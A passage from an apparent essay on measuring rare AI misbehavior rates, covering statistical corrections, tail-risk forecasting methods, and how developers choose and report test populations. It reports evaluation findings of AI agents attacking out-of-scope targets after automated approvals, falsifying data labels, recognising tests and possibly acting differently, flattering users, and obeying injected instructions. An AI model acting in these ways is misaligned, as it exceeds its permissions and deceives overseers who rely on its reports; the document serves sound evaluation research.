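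These ranges are too narrow if the failures cluster. Suppose the tasks came in groups of 11 from the same project, and that a flag on one task meant a 10% chance of a flag on each of the others. (OpenAI doesn't publish how its tasks group.) For groups of size *g* and a correlation *ρ* between tasks in a group, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$D=1+(g-1)\rho=1+10\times0.1=2.$$

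The 34 flags then carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the range widens to between 0.037% and 0.100%.

Clustering can matter much more when the tests find no misbehavior. An evaluator might produce 10,000 tests by writing 100 scenarios and generating 100 variants of each. If the variants of a scenario nearly always pass or fail together, the evaluator has about 100 independent tests. The upper limit is then 3%, or 300,000 misbehaviors in 10 million tasks instead of 3,000. When evaluators know the grouping, they can repeatedly resample whole groups and measure how much the estimate varies, instead of guessing *ρ*.

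The other factors are usually less certain than the rate. If each factor could independently be off by some multiple $f_j$, the product could be off by about

$$\exp\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j(\ln f_j)^2}.$$

Suppose the misbehavior rate is known to within a factor of 1.4, as Astra's roughly is, the safeguard miss rate to within a factor of 2, and the chance of harm to within a factor of 5. The expected number of harmful incidents is then uncertain by a factor of about 6.0. Measuring the misbehavior rate perfectly would only reduce this to 5.8. The developer would learn more by finding out what happened after past incidents.

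### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Suppose 1 reply in 100,000 is bad, and a grader catches 90% of bad replies but also flags 0.01% of good ones. A million replies contain 10 bad ones. The grader flags 9 of those and about 100 good replies, so only about 8% of the flagged replies are bad. The measured rate is 10.9 per 100,000, about eleven times the true rate.

If *r* is the true rate, *s* the share of real cases the grader catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the measured rate is

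$$r_{\text{obs}}=s\,r+f\,(1-r),$$

and solving for *r* gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$r=\frac{r_{\text{obs}}-f}{s-f}.$$

With the numbers above, the correction returns the true rate of 1 per 100,000, but it is sensitive to errors in *f* when *f* is much larger than *r*. If the evaluator believed that the false-alarm rate was 0.009% instead of 0.01%, the corrected rate would be 2.1 per 100,000. At 0.011%, it would be slightly below zero. Even if the evaluator knew the false-alarm rate exactly, the number of false alarms in a million replies would vary by about 10 either way, which is as large as the number of real cases.

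Having people check the flags is more reliable. Here they would review about 109 replies, confirm 9, and divide by 0.9 to allow for the cases the grader missed. The result still depends on *s*, which evaluators can measure by giving the grader known examples of misbehavior, but examples written for the purpose may be easier to spot than real ones.

The grader also needs to differ from the safeguard. Xu and colleagues warn that measuring with the same signals a platform uses for enforcement means "grading our own homework". If a filter blocks everything a classifier flags, running that classifier on the replies that got through will find nothing, and the filter's miss rate will look like zero.

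A low measured rate limits how high the false-alarm rate can be. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 violations of the self-harm policy per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so the grader's false-alarm rate for that category can't have been much above 0.004%. But false alarms could, in principle, account for most of that measured rate.

### An estimate for ChatGPT

Published volumes allow a rough count for ordinary chat. By mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day and it had more than 700 million weekly users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced more than 1.2 billion weekly users, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese technology news article. If messages grew in step with users, the daily total is now about

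$$2.5\text{ billion}\times\frac{1.2}{0.7}\approx4.3\text{ billion}.$$

Multiplying both volumes by GPT-5.4's measured rates gives the following daily numbers of policy-breaking replies.

| Category | Rate per 100,000 replies | At 2.5 billion replies a day | At 4.3 billion replies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 93,000 | 160,000 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 115,000 | 200,000 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 1.6 million | 2.7 million |
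| Sexual content | 110.2 | 2.8 million | 4.7 million |

So a rate of less than 0.004% corresponds to roughly 100,000 or 200,000 replies a day that break the self-harm policy. At this scale the chance of at least one event is no longer informative, because even a failure that happened once in a billion replies would happen about four times a day.

The estimate assumes one reply per message and the same number of messages per user as in mid-2025. That number may be too low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. If this increase applied to every user, the total would be 6.4 billion. It probably doesn't, because new users keep joining and the 50% figure leaves out people who sent nothing in their first four weeks.

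The most doubtful assumption is that every reply comes from a model like GPT-5.4 Thinking. ChatGPT has also used faster models, and newer ones have since replaced GPT-5.4. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would give about 370,000 a day instead of 2.7 million. The rates also cover only the filtered traffic that Williams and colleagues studied. Chance error is smaller, though the self-harm rate rests on about 26 cases in 700,000 replies, which is consistent with a true rate of 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000.

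The self-harm figure could easily be several times too high or too low. It is also a count of misbehaviors. Converting it to a count of harmful incidents would require values for *m* and *h*, which could differ greatly between a careless phrase and a set of instructions.

A similar estimate for agents lacks a figure for the number of tasks per user. The same announcement reported more than 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and Codex together. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) had reported more than 5 million for Codex alone. Some people run many tasks at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week.

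The estimate depends on the number of tasks per user, which is not available. Each task that the average user delegates per week adds 35 million tasks, which would produce about 22,000 serious flags at Astra's rate of 0.063%. This calculation also assumes that a rate from OpenAI's own employees applies to a far more varied public.

The expected number of incidents can also rise while the model improves, because people use it more. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If the number of tasks grew fivefold while the rate of serious misbehavior fell by 53%, as it did between Sol and Astra, the expected count would still rise by a factor of 2.3. Tasks are getting longer too. The share of individual users who submitted at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold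 over the same months, so a rate per task measured on last year's work may be too low for this year's.

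## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a test of one million, as the Poisson calculation showed. By the rule of three, a test of a million messages that finds no failures is still compatible with up to about 7,500 failures a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume.

Several research groups have tried to estimate lower rates without testing billions of messages. They measure how close the model comes to failing, or study altered versions of it that fail more often.

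### Rare prompts and rare responses

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because the model seldom produces it on any given prompt. Suppose Model P always fails on one prompt in a million and never fails on the rest, while Model R has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each prompt. Both models have the same overall failure rate.

An evaluator who takes one reply to each of 10 million different prompts should see about 10 failures from either model. If the evaluator instead takes 10,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, Model R should still fail about 10 times. Model P has a 99.9% chance of not failing at all, because the 1,000 prompts probably don't include one that triggers the failure. Model R has no trigger, but someone who finds one for Model P can reproduce the failure at will, and a developer can try to block that trigger.

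Real models combine the two patterns. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When each model gave one reply per request, always choosing its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request with the usual randomness, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen did so for 63.9%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

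*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) covers the related problem of predicting, from far fewer attempts, the share of prompts with at least one success in *k* attempts. The average chance of success isn't enough to predict this share, because for the same average, fewer prompts have a success when the chance varies between prompts. Uneven risk reduces the number of affected runs or users in the same way.

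### Extending a line from the worst test queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting how bad the worst prompts in a large deployment will be. The method relies on the fact that some test queries come closer to causing a failure than others, even if none causes one in a single reply.

1. Draw *m* test queries from the population that the model will face in deployment.
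2. For each query, estimate its elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behavior. One way is to sample many replies and count. For one exact piece of harmful text, the evaluator can calculate the probability directly from the model's token probabilities.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the survival *S*(*ψ*), the share of all queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
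5. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$.
6. For a deployment of *n* queries, find the score that one query in *n* should exceed. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives
$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values approach a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of the survival function is then nearly linear at high scores.

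On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds a fixed amount to the score, which multiplies the logarithm of *p* by a fixed factor. To see how quickly the forecast can rise, suppose that factor is one half.

| Number of queries | Failure probability that about one query should exceed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
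| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 |

An evaluator who sampled one reply to each of 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no failures. But the evaluator could use the elicitation probabilities to predict that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that produces a failure about a tenth of the time.

### The worst query and the total count

This forecast describes a single query, so it doesn't give the number of failures to expect. Suppose the worst of 100,000 queries fails 10% of the time. The expected number of failures is 0.1 if none of the others ever fails, but about 100 if each of them fails 0.1% of the time.

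The worst query matters most for attackers, because they can reuse it. If a prompt works 10% of the time, an attacker who tries it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. For ordinary use, the expected number of incidents is the sum of the failure probabilities of all the queries.

Jones and colleagues forecast two other quantities as well. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once:

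$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

To forecast aggregate risk, they simulated a deployment by drawing most queries' failure probabilities from the test results and the highest ones from the fitted line. They found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure. But aggregate risk doesn't show how many failures to expect, since it is close to 100% whether the expected number is 5 or 5,000.

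### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and made similar forecasts for the other two quantities. They compared the fitted line with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, including the low ones.

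| Quantity | Average error, line through the top scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query's probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test queries) | factor of 20 | factor of about 300 |

(These convert average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors.)

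The line did much better than the bell curve, but a factor of 50 is a large error. Its forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases. If the factor of 50 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The line underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of 10.

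Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and searched them for a keyword. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average factor of only about 1.5, and forecasts of whether it would fail more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

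The method also worked in a test without attackers. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts for jobs such as sales and medicine, and Jones and colleagues measured how likely each prompt made Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 in forecasting the worst prompt's probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was much smaller on questions where no test prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which are the ones where a developer would need a forecast. The errors on those questions were 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the simpler one.

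Each of these deployments was at most about a thousand times the size of its test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking that directly would be extremely expensive.

### Why the forecast can be too high or too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum divide the forecast's error into parts. One part comes from chance and tends to make the forecast too high even when the true tail is perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 score. The true rarity of that score varies from test to test, and on the logarithmic scale used for the line, it is greater on average than the method assumes. The fitted line therefore tends to predict scores that are too high.

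If the line is fitted to ten scores and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the forecast is too high on average, by as much as if the number of queries were multiplied by about 4.6. A forecast for 100,000 queries would then match, on average, the worst of about 460,000. For a deployment ten times the size of the test, the multiplier is about 2.2. This fits what Jones and colleagues found in an experiment on choosing between models for automated attacks. Their forecasts were somewhat too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

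The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

The most dangerous error occurs when a test happens to miss a rare, high-risk group of queries that appears in deployment. Suppose one query in 20,000 belongs to a group on which the model fails half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no queries from that group. A deployment of 100,000 queries should contain about five, and has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one.

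| | Test of 1,000 queries | Deployment of 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected queries from the dangerous group | 0.05 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one | 5% | 99.3% |
| Expected failures from the group, one reply each | 0.025 | 2.5 |

If the line through the ordinary queries puts the worst deployment query at 1 in 10,000, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 5,000. The ten points may still fit the line perfectly, because they all come from ordinary queries. A better fitting method wouldn't help if the ordinary queries carry no information about the dangerous ones. The evaluator would need about 60,000 test queries to have a 95% chance of including even one dangerous query.

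Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were too low on real prompts too. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, the public chat collection whose rates roughly matched ChatGPT's, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

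The test and deployment prompts in that example came from a random split of the same set, so a change in users can't explain the error. The cause could be a missed group or a tail that bends away from the line. An offensive first word is also a narrow measure of harm. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the method's usual tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In their main version, they block updates that reduce this error by directly raising a prompt's risk score.

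They tried this on a game in which a small model must keep a password secret. Highly effective attack prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained some. On passwords the model hadn't trained on, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error was about eight times smaller. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. However, the training requires deployment-sized sets of scored prompts, and a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

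### Estimating rare responses to one prompt

For rare responses, evaluators can use importance sampling, the method that corrected for over-represented scenarios, but apply it to replies. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity while it writes. They sample replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

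$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model produces reply *x*, *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the unsafe version does, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if a judge model labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those 100 was 2,000 times less likely under the original model than under the unsafe version. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the original model is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 500 replies from the original model would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one harmful reply.

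In the paper's tests, the method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. The judge can also make mistakes, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

The main statistical danger is that the sample misses one kind of failure, much like the missed group of queries. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million. The altered version fails in the first way half the time and in the second way once in 10 million replies. A sample of 1,000 replies from the altered version will almost certainly contain only the first kind of failure, giving an estimate of about half the true rate. One reply of the second kind would add 0.005 to the estimate, which is 5,000 times the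 true rate. The method is correct on average, but nearly every individual estimate is too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to limit this problem by training the altered version to produce the failure more often while penalizing it for moving too far from the original. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, they report that the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the computation used for training. But the events were appearances of particular tokens, which the researchers chose because they could check the true probabilities, and the largest model in the study had about 2.6 billion parameters. The estimates were also rough. With 128 samples on GPT-2, the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within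 a factor of, on average, about 16 of the true probability.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different approach, which repeatedly modifies generated text to move it toward the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tested it on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it never produced one.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered. It pauses a batch of replies partway through and uses signals from inside the model to group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies replies in the risky groups, drops some from the other groups, and adjusts the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, if 2 of 100 partial replies look risky, the method can replace them with 50 copies that together still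 count as 2%. If five of those copies end in failure, and no other reply does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02/50, or 0.2%. Poor grouping doesn't bias the average result, but it can remove the gain in efficiency.

### Extrapolating from a model that fails often

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) describes combining the original model with a less safe one and measuring how the mixtures behave. The researchers used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the internal direction associated with refusing requests removed. Before each token, they mix the two models' raw scores for the possible next tokens, with a share *α* from the original model.

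When *α* is low, the mixed model complies with harmful requests often enough that few runs are needed to measure the rate. They found that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as *α* rises, when the rate is below about 50%. If the mixed model complies 10% of the time at *α* = 0.6 and 1% at *α* = 0.7, extending the line to *α* = 1 gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

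The researchers took harmful requests that Qwen had refused in all 100 runs and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. Their method did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling. The comparison measured how well each method ranked the prompts, so it doesn't show how close the estimated rates were to the true ones. The importance sampling also used the less safe model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found reduced error, so a tuned version might have come closer to matching the researchers' method.

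The method needs a related model in which the failure is common, and nobody has shown that the straight line holds for other models or behaviors. But it works with any pass-or-fail test, including a multi-turn attack, because the evaluator only has to measure how often the mixed model fails.

### The queries each forecast assumes

An estimated rate of rare responses applies to the prompt tested, and a small change in wording can change that rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to one request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of replying harmfully to the worst rewording of that request.

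They then estimated the failure probabilities of 30% of the reworded requests and used them to forecast the highest failure probability among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, and the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. Forecasting failures on requests about new subjects would be harder.

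Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Past traffic or a small trial release can provide a suitable test sample, but as with deployment simulation, that sample won't include new uses or attackers' responses to the new model. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, the typical forecast error grew from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000.

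They also prove that two query distributions can be extremely similar by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst scores, if the deployment is large enough. A rare group of queries can determine the worst score while barely changing the overall distribution. A forecast based on ordinary ChatGPT prompts therefore wouldn't cover the tasks people give Codex, or the prompts attackers write after release.

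## Matching the population to the decision, and stating it

If a forecast for ChatGPT doesn't cover Codex, which population gives a model's real misbehavior rate? Philosophers of probability have long discussed the general question, which they call the reference class problem.

### One task, many classes

A 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. These classes have different death rates, so an insurer estimating his chance of dying within ten years must decide which to use. An agent's next task also belongs to many classes. The invented coding agent misbehaves in 0.21% of its ordinary work and in 10% of tasks where an access error blocks it, and a task that an access error has just blocked belongs to both classes.

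Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty affects every informative theory of probability, including theories that treat a probability as a degree of belief. When asked which figure is the true one, Hájek answers that every probability is relative to some condition. The agent has one chance of misbehaving given ordinary coding work and another given an access error, and there is no further chance that belongs to the task alone. Hájek concedes that this does not settle which figure someone should act on.

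The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but narrowness and reliability often conflict. Suppose a company's agent has failed in 20 of 10,000 past coding tasks, and in none of the 20 that changed the billing database. The billing tasks are the best match for the next billing task, but zero failures in 20 tasks is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

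*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) finds the same difficulty in predictions for individual patients. Calling the probability a degree of belief doesn't help, because a doctor still has to work out which facts should shape the belief. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can keep the problem small for systems that make many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. For example, if two ways of classifying tasks give different predictions for thousands of tasks, the outcomes will show that at least one is wrong, and an evaluator can correct it.

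### Four decisions

Decisions about AI models usually concern many tasks at once, which makes choosing a population easier than it is for a single case. The natural choice is the set of tasks the decision will affect, weighted by their stakes. Releasing a model affects millions of conversations, while giving an agent a password affects one company's work. The model's misbehavior rate can differ between the two, so one reported figure could serve both decisions only if one rate could be reliably converted into the other. That is unlikely, because GPT-5.4's failure rates on OpenAI's hard prompts ranged from 61 to more than 1,200 times its production rates.

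| Decision | Population | Unit of count | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer decides whether to release a model | Use expected after release, plus rare dangerous situations | Reply or agent task, by product | Expected frequency, with severe harms assessed separately |
| A company decides whether to give an agent access to its systems | The company's own tasks, with its permissions and instructions | Task, or month of work | Frequency times cost to the company |
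| A regulator estimates total harm | All use of all models, including developers' own tests | Harmful incidents per year | Volume times severity |
| A researcher compares models | One fixed set of cases for every model | The same for every model | Fixed before anyone sees the results |

A developer's alternative to releasing a model is usually to keep the old one in service. Let $V(x)$ be the number of tasks in scenario *x*, $p(x)$ the chance of misbehavior and $s(x)$ its severity, with subscript 1 if the developer releases the new model and 0 if it doesn't. The release changes the expected harm by

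$$\Delta H=\sum_x s(x)\,\big[V_1(x)\,p_1(x)-V_0(x)\,p_0(x)\big].$$

Only the change in *p* matters if people would use either model for the same work. But if they would give the new model riskier work, as Anthropic expected with Mythos Preview, harm can rise even when every *p* falls.

The population also depends on who gets the model. When OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), only a small group of trusted partners had access, but its forecasts were for general ChatGPT traffic. They were useful for the wider release planned for the following weeks but of little use for estimating rates among the partners. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol, and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It concluded that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk.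 A judgment like that requires an absolute rate in ordinary use, which a stress test can't supply.

A developer that looked at only one population could also misjudge whether a new model is better or worse than the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on a hard test of whether models encourage emotional dependence. It did better in early trials with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result. The hard test consisted mostly of very long conversations that already contained bad replies from older models. Together, the results suggest that the new model was better for the typical user, but perhaps not for people already deep in an unhealthy conversation.

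For a company giving an agent access to its systems, the company's own instructions may matter more than the developer's average misbehavior rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets, for instance by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, which should concern a company whose agents work overnight with nobody to answer them. Astra often considered that the exercises might be simulated, so UK AISI is unsure how far the results apply to real systems.

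If the agent reads email or web pages, the company also needs to know how often the agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in them (prompt injection). In OpenAI's automated test, attacks succeeded in 0.21% of queries with Astra, down from 3.77%. The security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own competitions and counted a scenario as a failure if any of 15 attempts succeeded. It estimated a rate of 8.5% for Astra, with safeguards on, and 27.0% for Sol. The rate fell by a factor of about 18 in OpenAI's test and about 3 in Gray Swan's. A company that expects persistent attackers should give more weight to Gray Swan's result, then test the agent on its own tasks with limited permissions.

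A regulator needs to know the total number of failures. Suppose one developer reports 5 failures per 100,000 tasks and handles a billion tasks a year, while another reports 50 per 100,000 and handles 10 million. The second developer's rate is ten times higher, but its model fails 5,000 times a year and the first developer's fails 50,000 times. System cards rarely give the volumes needed for this calculation. Totals are even harder to calculate for models that anyone can download, because no developer sees all their traffic. Customers often know more than developers about what happened after a failure, so a regulator would need incident reports from both.

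A researcher can compare models on situations that rarely occur in practice, as long as the choice of cases doesn't favor any model. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, like its hard prompts, is biased against older models, because attacker models wrote the jailbreaks to defeat past GPT models. OpenAI took half of them from an attacker whose work it hadn't used in training. This tests whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias.

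Apollo's simulated research task allows a more even comparison. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Part of the gap could still come from Astra recognizing the test more often. Apollo couldn't see Sol's reasoning, but Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. If the ranking depends on the weights, the researcher should report the separate rates.

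### The risk of flattering figures

The main objection to using a different population for each decision is that a developer can pick whichever one makes its model look best and then name a decision to match. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally safe older one on ten independent test sets. Leaving ties aside, each set has an even chance of favoring the newer model, so there is a 99.9% chance that at least one does. By publishing only that one, the developer could report an improvement that doesn't exist.

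Published figures can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI altered several benchmark results in its Astra announcement after posting it. In some cases Astra's numbers improved and those of Anthropic's models got worse. These were general benchmark scores, and corrections can be legitimate, but readers can judge them only if the developer records what changed and why. The Astra system card has a dated change log, in which OpenAI says it revised some health scores because of a misconfigured test.

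Requiring all developers to publish one standard figure would make selective reporting harder, but it would give them an incentive to train for the population that figure covered. A usage-weighted figure would also hide failures in rare, dangerous work. It seems better to allow several figures and limit developers' freedom to choose among them after seeing the results.

Developers can do this by fixing the population, exclusions, dates, categories and grader in advance, as Williams and colleagues did when they preregistered their forecasts. The method then has to stay the same until someone can check the forecast. After the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI changed its simulation so much that, by its own account, it could no longer fairly compare that card's forecasts with production rates. It also merged its hate and harassment tests into one. Running the old and new methods on the same sample would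 have taken more work but kept the comparison possible.

Publishing results by stratum (separately for each kind of user or task) makes it harder to hide a group for which the model got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early trials on real traffic, the main GPT-5 chat model was sycophantic (too eager to flatter or agree) 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paid users. If the mix of users stayed the same, the overall reduction was somewhere between those two numbers, but calculating it exactly would require the original rate in each group. Developers should therefore publish rates and counts for each stratum as well as percentage changes, so that readers can standardize the results to their own mix of work. But the developer still chooses the strata, and narrow ones may contain too few failures to measure or may reveal a customer's business.

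Outside checking is the strongest remedy and the hardest to arrange. UK AISI and Apollo tested Astra in their own scenarios, so they couldn't confirm its 0.063% rate of serious misbehavior on OpenAI's coding tasks. Apollo had only three days, and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. Outside testers would have to read employees' code and conversations to verify that rate, and private chats to verify a rate for ChatGPT.

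A developer could let auditors work inside the company to draw the random sample, run the graders, check some of the labels by hand and publish only the totals. This would catch a misleading sample or a lenient grader without releasing anyone's conversations. It wouldn't cover conversations the developer has no right to read, such as traffic from many enterprise accounts.

### How developers describe their test populations

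OpenAI's description of its Production Benchmarks, the hard test sets for disallowed content, has become clearer over time. In August 2025, OpenAI described them as "conversations representative of production data" but added that it had designed them to be more challenging. A reader who noticed only the first statement could have mistaken the failure rates for those in ordinary ChatGPT use.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two months later, shows why a warning is needed. It reports that the August version of ChatGPT's default model failed 72.7% of a new set of mental health conversations, and an October update failed 7.4%. OpenAI wrote beside these results, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Failures on this set fell by 90%, whereas OpenAI says the update reduced substandard responses by 65% to 80%.

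By November 2025, OpenAI was describing the conversations as "representative of challenging examples from production data". In the GPT-5.2 card, it repeated the warning about error rates. The GPT-5.5 card has separate sections for challenging and representative prompts. In the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI also stated which users' conversations it sampled, that it excluded conversations with images and other media, and how many failures it expected per 100,000 replies.

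For Astra, OpenAI extended its warnings to several other tests, including those for users under 18 and those using conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Its coding-deception test also left out the standard instructions that discourage deception in OpenAI's own products, so both the tasks and the system differed from ordinary use. The card's section on harmful requests reports only results on challenging prompts and, unlike for Sol, gives no forecast for ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Readers who are warned that a rate doesn't describe average traffic can avoid mistaking it for the average, but they still don't know what the average rate is.

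In its cards for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic separates results for its app from results for the API without a system prompt. Many API customers write their own system prompt, so neither result describes their product exactly. A fix can also help one group and not the other. Anthropic dealt with some child-safety problems in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 largely by updating claude.ai's system prompt, which presumably didn't help API customers who hadn't added similar instructions.

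A misbehavior rate can be hard to interpret even when the report clearly names the system. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioral audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that confusing wording and incomplete results make it hard to determine even how often this awareness occurs. It also points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the misbehavior rates from the same audit up or down.

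The misuse risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities, such as those relevant to biological weapons, and includes sections on outside testing and on whether the model deliberately underperformed. These tests measure capability, so ordinary traffic would be the wrong population for them, and their results aren't comparable to OpenAI's forecasts per 100,000 replies.

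### Legal requirements

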